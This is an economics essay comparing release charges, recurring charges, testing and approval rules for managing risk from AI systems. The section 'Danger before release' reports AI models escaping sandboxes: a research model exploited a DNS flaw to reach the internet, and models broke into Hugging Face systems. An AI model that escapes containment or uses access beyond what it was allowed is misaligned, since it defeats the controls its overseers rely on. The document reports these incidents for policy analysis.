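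For the optimal recurring charge, the matching release charge is τ/(ρ + λ − g). This equals the present value of all the release's expected harm that the firm does not bear, so it is the recommended charge for a yes-or-no decision under Pigou's rule. The table gives both charges for the example sector at the slower growth rate.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Recurring charge, as a share of yearly output | Matching release charge, in years of output |
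|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 71% | 11.2 |
| 10 | 13% | 47% | 7.3 |
| 20 | 8% | 30% | 4.7 |
| 30 | 5% | 19% | 2.9 |
| 40 | 3% | 12% | 1.8 |

### What the equivalence assumes

For the timing not to matter, the developer must be able to pay the full charge at release. After 40 years, when the firm in the table should switch, it would owe nearly two years' output at once. The new technology increases its output by only about 21% of the yearly total, so the release charge would equal more than eight years of that gain. An established company might borrow the money at 4%. But a start-up whose investors expect 15% a year would save (0.15 + 0.01) × 20 = 3.2 a year by delaying a release charge of 20, so that charge would burden it about three times as much as a recurring charge of 1.

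The developer also has to be indifferent to risk, because the two charges cost the same only on average. If a disaster ends the payments after two years, the developer will have paid 20 under the release charge but only about 2 under the recurring one.

The developer must also expect the announced schedule to hold. If it expects the legislature to cut a release charge from 20 to 15 next year, waiting a year saves it about 6, rather than the 1 it would save if the charge stayed at 20. A release charge with an announced start date has the opposite effect, because developers can avoid it by releasing early. An expected cut in a recurring charge does not give the developer this reason to delay, because it would get the lower rate even if it had already released.

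Recurring charges have a different weakness, which is that the government may give in to pressure to drop the charge once a release is irreversible and the charge can no longer prevent it. Suppose developers expect to pay 1 a year for only the first five years after each release. Those payments have a present value of about 4.4, so the charge delays release only as much as a permanent charge of 0.22 a year would. Acemoglu and Lensman raise a related doubt, that a tax on firms after a disaster may not be credible because every firm that can give up the technology will already have done so.

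In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) examine this commitment problem for a wide range of policies, including one-off and yearly charges. They look for policies that give the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know exactly what the developer wants or what it will learn. The only such policy that never gives the regulator a reason to change course later is a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, with no charge below the cap. This result does not favour either timing, but it suggests that a government relying on a charge should make the schedule hard to change, for example by writing the formula into law.

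The developer and the government must also agree on their estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks a disaster is impossible treats a constant release charge of 20 as equivalent to a recurring charge of 0.8 rather than 1.

Finally, the developer must have nothing left to decide after release. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector uses the new technology completely or not at all, so no one chooses the scale. A firm could switch back before a disaster but never wants to, because the technology keeps improving and looks safer every year. AI developers do keep deciding how widely to deploy a system and whether to withdraw it. A recurring charge can still influence those decisions, but a release charge already paid cannot.

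## What does each timing do to a developer's decisions when it does matter?

Two levies expected to raise the same total can lead a developer to different choices about how many customers to serve, whether to fix faults and when to withdraw a system. Which one leads to better choices depends on when the danger arises.

### Release risk and running risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction between dangers to humanity as a whole. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and a step risk comes from moving to a new one. An asteroid strike is a state risk, because the chance of one grows with every year that people have no way to deflect asteroids. The total size of a step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes. *State vs. step risk* suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a step risk,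 but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the risk of extinction builds gradually as the economy grows.

An AI product usually carries both release risk, which withdrawing the product later cannot undo, and running risk, which stops growing when people stop using it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the danger would remain if the developer switched the system off the day after launch. The danger would remain if criminals had already copied the model, but not if they needed the developer's servers to plan each attack.

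A harm counts toward the running risk of the period when the danger arises, even if somebody gets hurt later. Suppose someone learns from a system in March how to make a toxin, and uses it in December, after the developer has withdrawn the system. The harm counts toward March's running risk, because withdrawing the system in February would have prevented it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put the distinction between the two kinds of risk into mathematical form. In a simplified version of their model, society introduces new technologies at a speed v, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is proportional to v^ζ. Getting from one level of technology to the next takes a time proportional to 1/v, so with safety policy held fixed, the total danger along the way is proportional to

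v^ζ × 1/v = v^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 0, all the danger comes from the state of technology, and doubling the speed of progress halves the total danger because society spends half as long at each level of technology. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed danger, and speed does not change the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total.

As the middle case shows, a release charge that only postpones a release does not reduce release risk unless something becomes safer in the meantime, for example because hospitals patch their software. Otherwise, the charge reduces this risk only if it stops the release or leads the developer to release a safer version. Running risk, by contrast, falls with every month of use that a charge prevents.

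Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result could be read as an objection to any levy that slows AI down. They find that faster progress typically lowers the total chance of a catastrophe, because society spends less time in dangerous states and becomes willing to give up more for safety as it gets richer. In their illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points for a civilisation with a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. In the 2025 version of the paper, they add that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

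But these results are about technology as a whole. The 2024 version also includes an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures stay on their old schedule, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies, and they favour targeted measures that do little to slow general progress. A charge based on how dangerous a system is fits that advice better than a tax on all computation.

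### One system under three charges

In this invented example, which ignores interest, a developer expects a system to earn a profit of $100 million a month for 12 months. That profit is the system's whole benefit to society. The release creates $400 million of expected harm to outsiders, and each month of use adds $40 million. Over the year, the benefit is $1,200 million and the harm is $880 million, so society gains $320 million.

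The government could collect the $880 million at release, in monthly payments of $73.3 million, or as $400 million at release plus $40 million a month. If everything goes to plan, the developer keeps $320 million in all three cases. The table shows what the developer does when the plan is different, or when something unexpected happens halfway through the year.

| Situation | Best for society | $880m at release | $73.3m a month | $400m at release plus $40m a month |
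|---|---|---|---|---|
| The launch would last only two months | Hold back | Holds back | Releases | Holds back |
| Monthly profit falls to $30m | Withdraw | Keeps running | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| Monthly profit falls to $60m | Keep running | Keeps running | Withdraws | Keeps running |
| Expected harm rises to $200m a month | Withdraw | Keeps running | Keeps running, unless the charge rises above $100m | Keeps running, unless the monthly charge rises above $100m |

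### From training to withdrawal

The developer first decides whether to train the model, and any charge it expects to pay later makes training less attractive. If training cost $350 million, a developer that paid no levy would make $850 million and go ahead, although society would lose $30 million. All three charges would stop it, because they leave only $320 million to cover the cost of training. But none of them accounts for harm that training itself could cause, or affects a model the developer never means to release.

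Neither a release charge nor a recurring charge on customers' use applies while only the developer's own staff use the model. Both can encourage a developer to keep a model in-house, because they make release less profitable.

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, the flat monthly charge is too low to stop a short launch. A two-month launch would bring $200 million of benefit and $480 million of expected harm. The developer would pay only $147 million and make $53 million, while society lost $280 million. A developer might plan such a launch to win customers before a better model is ready. The $880 million release charge prevents it, but also prevents some good launches. An eight-month launch should go ahead, because it would bring $800 million of benefit and $720 million of expected harm, but the developer would lose $80 million under the release charge. With the combined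 charge, the developer goes ahead if the launch will last at least seven months, which is also the right cut-off for society.

The developer then chooses how many people to serve, and a fixed sum does not affect that choice even if it is charged every month. Suppose the system has 10 million users, so the running harm is $4 per user each month. Another million users would add $3 million of profit and $4 million of expected harm. The developer would turn them away if it had to pay $4 for each of them, but not if it paid a fixed sum. A recurring charge therefore has to rise with use to limit scale. The government could instead sell a licence at release for a stated number of users and charge again for any increase, but the later payments would work much like a charge on use.

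Repairs depend even more on how the government sets the charge. Suppose that halfway through the year, the developer could spend $100 million on a repair that cuts the monthly harm from $40 million to $10 million. Over the remaining six months, the repair would prevent $180 million of harm. It would not reduce the charge for a developer that has already paid in full or owes a fixed monthly sum. But if the monthly charge follows the measured danger, the repair saves the developer $180 million in charges, which is more than it costs.

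A release charge based on an assessment rewards only the safety work that the developer does before the assessment. The developer could pass with strict filters and loosen them a month later when customers complain, and only a later assessment with money at stake would give it a reason to keep them strict.

The last decision is when to withdraw the system. The developer cannot recover money paid at release (a sunk cost), so it keeps the system running as long as it earns any profit. When monthly profit falls to $30 million, society loses $10 million for every month the system stays in use.

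The flat monthly charge leads to the opposite mistake when profit before the charge falls to $60 million a month. Each month of use is still worth $20 million more than the harm it does, but the developer would lose $13 million a month, so it stops. About $33 million of each payment is for the danger of the release, which stopping cannot undo.

If expected harm rises to $200 million a month, perhaps because criminals have found a new way to misuse the system, no charge fixed in advance works. The system still earns $100 million a month, and a charge of $73.3 million or $40 million leaves part of that profit, so the developer still gains by running it. The government has to raise the recurring charge quickly, because each month of delay costs society a net $100 million. A legislature that sets rates once a year would be too slow, so the law would need to let a regulator revise the rate as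 evidence comes in. In an emergency, an order to switch the system off would be even faster.

### Matching the charge to the risk

The combined charge works because it puts a price on each danger at the point where the developer can still avoid it. Let π be the profit in a given month and h the expected harm from running the system that month, and let H be the expected harm from the release itself. The government charges R at release and c each month. The developer releases the system if

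Σ(π − c) > R,

where Σ means the sum over all the months that it expects to run the system. Later, it keeps the system running if it expects π − c to add up to more than zero over some further period. The right decisions for society follow from the same two tests, with h in place of c and H in place of R. The developer therefore makes the right choice both times if R = H and c = h. In other words, the government should charge for release risk at release and for running risk during use. This is Pigou's rule applied to two decisions, since H is the extra harm from releasing the system and h is the extra harm from running it for one more month.

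A moderate error in dividing the total between the release charge and the monthly charge does little damage. This matters because the rule requires two estimates of harm, and a regulator may struggle to produce even one. Suppose the regulator charges $300 million at release and $48.3 million a month, which adds up to $880 million over the year. The developer makes the same choices as under the correct charge in the first three situations in the table. It chooses wrongly only in close cases. For example, it would go ahead with a six-month launch that made it $10 million while society lost $40 million.

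A young company may not have $400 million at release, so the government could let it pay in instalments, with the whole balance due if it withdraws the system. Twelve monthly instalments of $33.3 million, plus the $40 million a month for running risk, come to the same $73.3 million a month as the flat charge. But a developer that stopped after two months would still owe $333 million, so it would have no reason to attempt the two-month launch. If its profit fell to $60 million a month, it would carry on, because stopping would not reduce its debt for the release. However, a company that goes bankrupt may never pay the balance.

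### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of an open OpenAI model for more safety checks, because the company could not take the model back once it was out, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

The matching rule works for published weights if running risk means only danger that the person paying the charge can stop. All the developer's risk from publishing the weights is then release risk, because it can no longer limit or stop the use of other people's copies. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch. Under a broader definition, the rule would seem to call for a monthly charge, since much of the harm may build up month by month as people use their copies. But that would amount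 to a release charge paid in instalments, and a later government might cancel the remaining ones.

This can make the release charge much larger. Suppose people use copies of the example system for 36 months, and each month adds $40 million of expected harm. The developer should then pay $1,840 million when it publishes the weights ($400 million plus 36 × $40 million). If it kept the model on its own servers, it would pay $400 million at release and $40 million for each month it chose to keep running it.

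The government could charge some of the people who run the copies directly. A cloud company that offers the model to its customers can stop offering it, so a monthly charge would affect its decisions. If such companies account for half of the later harm, the government could charge them a total of $20 million a month and reduce the developer's release charge to $1,120 million. Charging both the developer and the cloud companies for the same harm would discourage releases that are worth having.

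A harder problem is that developers often earn little from models they give away. In the example, profit stands for the whole benefit, which would be wrong for a free model that helps thousands of researchers and businesses. If releasing the weights brought $3 billion of benefit and the developer received only $100 million of it, a charge of $1,840 million would block a release that would leave society $1,160 million better off. To correct this, the government would have to pay the developer for the benefit to others or subtract that benefit from the charge, which in this case would leave nothing to pay. Developers would then have a strong incentive to exaggerate how useful their free models are.

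### Danger before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A release charge would apply only to external deployment, but one of the incidents OpenAI describes happened during research. On 20 September, a research model still in training exploited a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. It got around OpenAI's network barriers and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

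Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the model had reached another company's chatbot. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI then kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, and set AI agents to look for weaknesses in those services. The agents found a way to get some internet access through almost every one. California has since sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

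The danger can grow when training ends and employees begin to use a model. IT之家 explains that OpenAI's staff can give a model wider access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, says that the next OpenAI and Anthropic models outperform every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests. Employees said that some of these models might never reach the public, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk.

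A levy that starts at release could make developers rely more on internal use. Suppose the developer in the example has enough computers to serve customers or to use the model for its own research, but not both, and that the research is worth $30 million a month. The developer would earn $320 million from release after the combined charge and $360 million from a year of internal use, so it keeps the model in-house. If internal use also causes $10 million of expected harm a month, society gains $240 million from it, compared with $320 million from release. Charging $10 million a month for internal use would reduce the developer's earnings from it to $240 million, so the developer would release the model. Such research can be very valuable. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous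 problems in mathematics.

A charge on training could give developers a reason to contain their models better. Suppose a poorly contained training run carries $50 million of expected harm, and an 11-day pause to improve security would cut that to $5 million. If the developer makes $100 million a month in profit and loses 11 days of it, the pause costs about $37 million. That is worthwhile for society but not for the developer. If the developer had to pay a charge equal to the expected harm, pausing would save it $45 million, which is more than the pause costs. A flat charge on the amount of computation would not give it this reason to pause, because the completed run would use the same amount either way.

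OpenAI paused without any such charge, so a company can stop for other reasons. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI had written in August 2026 that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A charge that depended on containment would make rivals that skipped this work pay for the danger, which would reduce their advantage from skipping it.

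OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already treats some dangers as independent of release. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The government could use these documents to set the charge for each run.

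A charge on training would also need evidence from outsiders. For example, ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. But a company might be less open with evaluators if their findings could raise its tax bill by $45 million, and it might not look as hard for its own incidents.

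Charging for internal use could also reduce what developers learn from it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. If every internal trial cost as much as full internal use, companies might run fewer trials and discover more of these failures after release. A charge based on expected harm would largely avoid this, because it would be lower for a short, closely watched trial, which is likely to do less harm.

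The right balance between a charge on training and one on release depends partly on when a delay does the most good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that it is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That would favour a light charge on training and a heavier one on release. The release charge could fall as safety testing progressed, which would give developers a reason to wait. But OpenAI's research model got onto the internet while still in training, before such a pause would have begun, so a government that followed Bostrom's timing would still need to require good containment during training.

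### When an update counts as a release

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use and for other companies to build into their products. Six days later it began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, Exame reports. Depending on how a law defines a release, these could count as one, two or three. If the charge were $400 million per release, OpenAI would owe $400 million, $800 million or $1.2 billion.

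The law cannot rely on names or version numbers to decide what counts as a new release, because companies choose them. If every update counted, developers would put off security fixes or save them up for one large update. If only the first version counted, a developer could release a weak model, pay a small charge, and then upgrade it.

A better approach is to charge for each increase in release risk. When a developer updates a model or makes it more widely available, it would pay

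the new expected harm from release − the highest amount already charged,

or nothing if the result is negative. Suppose the developer has paid $400 million and an update raises the expected harm from release to $450 million. It pays another $50 million. A security fix that adds no danger costs it nothing. Splitting the release into stages does not save money either, because stages at $100 million, $250 million and $400 million lead to payments of $100 million, $150 million and $150 million, which add up to the same $400 million.

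This formula requires a new assessment whenever the danger may have increased, and the law would have to specify which changes trigger one. Publishing the weights should always count, as should opening a restricted model to the general public. Giving a model new tools, such as live internet access, or training it much further might also count. Some of these changes will turn out to be harmless, in which case the developer pays only for the assessment.

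The definition of a release matters less for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can usually reverse a bad update, so most of the added danger is running risk, and a monthly charge applies to whatever version is in use that month. If an update raised the example system's running harm from $40 million to $55 million a month, the developer would owe another $15 million a month until it reversed the update or made it safer, whether or not the update counted as a release.

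## What if the risk is uncertain and the developer and regulator disagree about it?

A levy on expected harm needs an estimate of that harm, and the developer may not accept the regulator's. Even AI scientists who have won computing's Turing Award disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about it, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey on extreme risks from AI in which the 75th-percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate.

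Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that when the developer and regulator disagree about the risk, a government does better to require a limited test and then allow or forbid a full release than to charge a levy. Their argument is sound within their model, but it rules out fewer kinds of levy than the conclusion suggests.

### A test before full release

The model has one developer, a large number of households and two periods, which stand for the short run and the long run. Each user adds the same amount of harm to other people. In the first period, the developer can sell its system to everyone or only to a test group. In the second, it can sell to everyone or withdraw the system, which ends the harm.

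A larger test group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. A test with m users produces a result with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α, between 0 and 1, is lower when small tests are more informative. Everyone sees the result.

The developer expects no more harm than the regulator does, and usually less, but the regulator does not know how optimistic the developer is. Their disagreement is sincere, and nothing they could tell each other before the test would resolve it. Guerreiro and colleagues use the regulator's beliefs to measure society's gains and losses.

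Without a levy, a developer that bears none of the harm sells to everyone at once. A developer that would bear some of the harm may choose to test on a limited group first. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. The researchers now cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos as an example. But a developer that tests voluntarily still chooses a larger test group than is best for society, because it counts only its own share of the harm.

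### Charging for the harm that happens

Suppose a licence is worth $10 to each user, and the developer sells it for $10. The regulator expects each licence to cause $15 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $6. An ex post tax makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs. The developer expects to pay $6, so it foresees a profit of $4 and releases the system. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $5 on each licence. If the developer also expected $15 of harm, it would foresee a loss of $5 and correctly hold the system back.

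The government could try to correct for the developer's optimism by charging a multiple of the damage. If the charge were 2.5 times the damage, a developer that expected $6 of damage would expect to pay $15. But the regulator would have to know the developer's estimate to set the right multiple, and no multiple would deter a developer that expected no harm.

This argument assumes that the regulator is right. If the true expected harm is $6, the release is worth $4 a licence to society. The ex post tax would allow it, but a cautious regulator would not. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that ex post taxes work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two disagree little, and the government can enforce payment. The case against such taxes is therefore stronger when the developer's confidence comes from wishful thinking than when it comes from better information.

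### Charging for the harm the regulator expects

An ex ante tax avoids much of this problem because the regulator bases the tax on its own estimate of the harm. The developer has to pay $15 a licence whatever it believes, so it does not release the system.

This works well in the second period. If the test shows that the harm is only $5 a licence, the regulator charges $5, and the developer releases the system and makes $5. If the harm is still $15, the charge exceeds the price and the developer withdraws. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a simpler tax also gives the right result. The regulator charges nothing if society gains from the release and the whole price if it does not.

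Strictly, the charge should also correct for any disagreement about the harm the developer itself will suffer. But if the developer suffers no more harm than one household in a million does, it bears at most $0.000015 of the $15, and the correction is less than a thousandth of a cent.

The failure lies in the size of the first-period test. When the expected harm of a test user exceeds the benefit, the best test size is

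m = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the number of households. Λ, the information ratio, is the gain per household that an informative test is expected to bring later, divided by the expected net loss from each test user.

Suppose the two periods matter equally and the regulator thinks an informative test has a 1% chance of showing that the harm is only $5. A full release would then bring a net gain of $5 per household, or $0.05 in expectation. Each test user costs society $5 ($15 of harm less $10 of benefit), so the regulator's information ratio is 0.05/5 = 0.01. The developer faces the same $15 charge but puts the chance of a good result at 1.5%, so its ratio is 0.015. The two ratios can be close even when the two sides disagree widely about the harm, because the developer is predicting whether the test will persuade the regulator.

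With a million households, κ = 10,000 and α = 0.5, the regulator wants a test on

10,000 × (0.5 × 0.01 × 100)² = 2,500 users.

The developer chooses 10,000 × 0.75² = 5,625. The table values each test by the regulator's beliefs.

| Users in the test | Chance of a result | Expected gain later | Expected loss during the test | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50% | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
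| 5,625 | 75% | $37,500 | $28,125 | $9,375 |
| 10,000 | 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

The developer's test still benefits society, but by a quarter less than the best test would. A developer that put the chance of a good result at 2% would test on 10,000 users, and that test would not benefit society at all.

If the regulator knew the developer's beliefs, it could fix this by raising the charge to $17.50 per test user, which would bring the 1.5% developer down to 2,500. A developer that shared the regulator's beliefs would owe only $15. Asking developers what they believe would not help, because they would all claim to be pessimistic to get the lower rate.

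Society can still get most of the value of the best test if the regulator has to set one rate for everyone. Suppose half of developers put the chance at 1% and half at 1.5%. The best single rate is then $16.50. At that rate, the pessimists test on about 1,480 users, which gives society 95% of the best test's value, and the optimists test on about 3,330, which gives it 98%.

A single rate works less well when disagreement is wider. If the optimists put the chance at 5%, the best single rate rises to about $32. A developer that agrees with the regulator then tests on only about 130 users, and society gets 41% of the value of the best test. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a single rate generally falls short, but the size of the shortfall depends on how much developers' beliefs vary, which nobody has measured.

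This problem does not arise if nobody can reverse the release. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this case as a single decision, since there is no later choice that test results could change. The regulator should then allow the system if its benefit exceeds its expected harm and forbid it otherwise. A release charge equal to the regulator's estimate of that harm would lead to the same decision, so disagreement does little to weaken the case for such a charge on published model weights.

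The charge may also need to cover harm to users. For example, people who rely on a language model for quick results may overlook the effect on their memory. If each user suffers $3 of harm without noticing, the price stays at $10, and the developer gets no signal that the system is worth only $7. The right charge is then $18. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such harms widen the gap between what the developer does and what is best for society.

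### Requiring a test and then approving the release

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the test to 2,500 users. After the test, the regulator approves a full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least 2,500 users, so they all test on exactly that many, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe.

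This rule would not work for a developer more cautious than the regulator. Such a developer might test on only 1,000 users, and an upper limit cannot make it test on more. The model assumes that no such developer exists.

The regulator still needs to estimate the harm. To choose the limit, it also has to know what the system is worth to users and how much a test is likely to reveal. These requirements remove part of the informational advantage that Masur and Posner saw in taxes.

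A more serious weakness is that approval, like a flat fee, does not reward precautions. If the developer of an approved system could cut its harm from $5 to $2 per licence by spending $1 on better filters, it would have no financial reason to do so unless it were charged for expected harm. The model assumes that the developer cannot change the harm per user, so it doesn't show that approval is better than a levy when precautions can reduce harm. A government could use both, with a limit during the test and a charge after approval.

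Guerreiro and colleagues also admit, in footnotes and an appendix, that a tax can have the same effect as their remedy. The developer pays no tax if it tests on exactly 2,500 users. If it tests on any other number, it pays all its revenue from the test plus a sum that cancels the value of what it learns. For a test on 5,625 users, the tax would be $56,250 in revenue plus $7.5 million. The government could instead subsidize developers for testing on 2,500 users.

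A less strange levy would have two rates, such as $15 for each of the first 2,500 test users and more than $510 for each one after that. Even a developer certain that the test would clear its system would stop at 2,500, because at that point one more user adds at most $500 to the value of the expected information and $10 to revenue. The developer would also pay for the expected harm of the test, which it does not do under a simple limit. The levy in the model fails because it charges a constant rate per user, which a levy does not have to do.

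### When the developer cannot pay

In a separate appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer and regulator agree about the harm. They model limited liability by assuming that the developer can never pay more in a period than it earns in that period.

The limit badly weakens an ex post tax. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each licence does $150 of harm and a 90% chance that it does none. The expected harm is $15, but the developer can pay at most $10, so it expects to pay only $1 and releases the system.

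An ex ante tax still works in the second period, because a $15 charge takes the full $10 price and leaves the developer nothing to gain from a release. In the first period, the developer would lose $5 on each test user if it could pay the full charge. But it can pay only $10, so the test costs it nothing, and it tests on all 10,000 users needed for a conclusive result. Society then gains nothing from the test. The two-rate levy would fail for the same reason, but a limit on users would still work.

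The assumption is unfavorable to taxes, because an established developer could pay for a small test out of its other income. This part of the argument therefore applies mainly to start-ups and to harms large enough to bankrupt any developer.

The recommendation has also changed between versions of the paper. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor required testing was enough. They preferred combining required testing with liability for harm, and wrote that this came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even with limited liability. They now recommend combining testing with approval. The change shows how much the ranking of policies depends on what the model includes.

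### Prices and limits

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared charges with limits when the regulator does not know a firm's costs. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, a limit is better than a charge when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because a small mistake in the charge then causes a large mistake in the quantity.

The cost of regulating an AI developer is the profit it loses by serving fewer users, and the benefit is the harm avoided. Suppose the developer has q million users, and the next one would bring it a profit of either $12 − q or $8 − q. The regulator thinks the two cases are equally likely. The next user would also cause $3 × q of harm, perhaps because hospitals can cope with a few attackers but not with many. The best number of users is 3 million in the first case and 2 million in the second.

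A charge of $7.50 per user, which is right on average, leads the developer to serve either 4.5 million or 0.5 million users. Each is 1.5 million away from the best number for that case, and society loses $4.5 million. A limit of 2.5 million users is off by only 0.5 million, and society loses $0.5 million.

If the slopes are swapped, so that profit falls by $3 for each additional million users and harm rises by $1, the best numbers of users stay the same, but a charge of $2.50 leads to about 3.2 million or 1.8 million users. The loss from the charge is then only about $56,000, while the loss from the limit is still $0.5 million.

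In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, every user does the same harm, so the marginal benefit of regulation is constant and Weitzman's rule would favour a charge. They prefer a limit only because of the hidden disagreement, which Weitzman did not consider. A regulator facing both steeply rising harm and overconfident developers would have two separate reasons to limit use.

### When the two sides agree

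Charges work much better when the developer and regulator agree about the risk. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares policies for two competing technologies when everyone starts with the same beliefs about their dangers. Under his assumptions about research, a tax equal to expected harm leads firms to adopt the right technologies and scientists to work on the right ones.

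Gans then assumes that, for political reasons, the government can tax a technology only after evidence shows that it is harmful. Payment after harm does at least as well as this restricted tax, the restricted tax does at least as well as a ban on adoption, and a ban on research does worst.

The reason is that the restricted tax ignores suspected harm. Suppose two technologies of equal quality each bring a benefit of 2. The first is known to cause damage of 1.5, and the second has a one-in-three chance of causing the same damage, so its expected damage is 0.5. If only the first is taxed, 20% of the economy uses the first technology. The best share is 25%, because the second technology is riskier than its users recognise. Either liability or a tax on both technologies would lead to the best share. Under liability, users of the second technology would expect to pay 0.5 on average. A levy on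 AI should therefore cover dangers that are likely but unproven, or it will push developers towards systems that nobody has examined closely.

Gans's ranking changes when the damage is so great that no further improvement in the technology could outweigh it. He writes that this strengthens the case for a ban. This argument would apply to a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but not to most everyday errors.

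### How much a limited release can teach

As Gans argued in his paper on learning from adoption, people may have to use a system before anyone can discover its harms. If the government can reverse adoption, his model favours full early use or none at all. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, full use is best when the chance of harm is below about 39%. (The formula in the draft has a minus sign where the calculation requires a plus, which would put the threshold too high.)

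The result differs from that of Guerreiro and colleagues' small test because the two models make different assumptions about how quickly a test becomes informative. In Gans's model, use by 1% of the population has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm that exists. In the numerical example above, a test on 1% of the million households is certain to produce a result. A regulator choosing between a small trial and a broad release would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth. Common failures, such as bad advice, might show up among a few thousand users, but a rare criminal use might not.

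Gans also finds that a limited release can be useful even if nobody can reverse it. If the chance of harm is 25%, immediate full use breaks even on average. Starting with half of the population gains about 0.17, because the government can still stop the other half from adopting a harmful system. Guerreiro and colleagues miss this possibility because they treat an irreversible release as one decision. If a developer can release a system in stages, even permanent ones, a charge on each stage gives it a reason to wait for evidence from the previous stage.

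Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can learn simply by waiting, but Guerreiro and colleagues quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thinks that developers have to "ship product and learn".

### Limits that move with the evidence

Learning can also make a developer take more risk. Suppose a developer gains $1 million from each further stage of work if its technology is safe and loses $9 million if it is dangerous, while society gains the same $1 million or loses $99 million. The developer wants to continue if it is more than 90% sure the technology is safe, but continuing benefits society on average only if the probability of safety is above 99%. As months pass without an accident, the developer's confidence rises to 95%. It then continues because it expects to gain $0.5 million from the next stage, although society's expected loss is $4 million.

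Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern "weak optimism". It is likely when harms are rare and extreme, because each month without harm looks like evidence of safety. In this example, a charge of $0.9 million per stage would stop the developer at the right point. But if the developer stood to lose only $4 million, it would pay the charge and continue at anything above 98%. More generally, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under a constant tax on development, the worst kind of learning can leave society with losses of any size.

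They again recommend an adjustable limit with no charge below it. This leaves the developer free to stop in response to bad news that only it has seen. If a developer wants to stop even though it accepts more risk than society would like, society would want it to stop too. The limit protects against cases where the developer is too confident to stop. The 2024 version added a fixed fee paid at the start, which raises money without affecting when the developer stops, much like a flat release charge.

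The argument for charging nothing below the limit holds only if the developer has something to lose. A developer that bears none of the harm from cyberattacks has no reason to stop when it learns that criminals are using its model, so it will continue up to the limit. Charging it for the risk it runs gives it a reason to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo's focus on the worst case makes sense for catastrophes but may be too cautious for ordinary harms, and they write that such robustness is not always a good guide to policy.

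### Why the recommendations differ

The models disagree less about economics than about who knows what and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

| Work | What the two sides believe | Can a release be reversed? | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | The developer is more optimistic, and the regulator can't tell by how much | Yes, in the main model | A limited test, then approval |
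| Gans, on two technologies | They agree | Yes | A tax on expected harm, or liability if the government can tax only proven harm |
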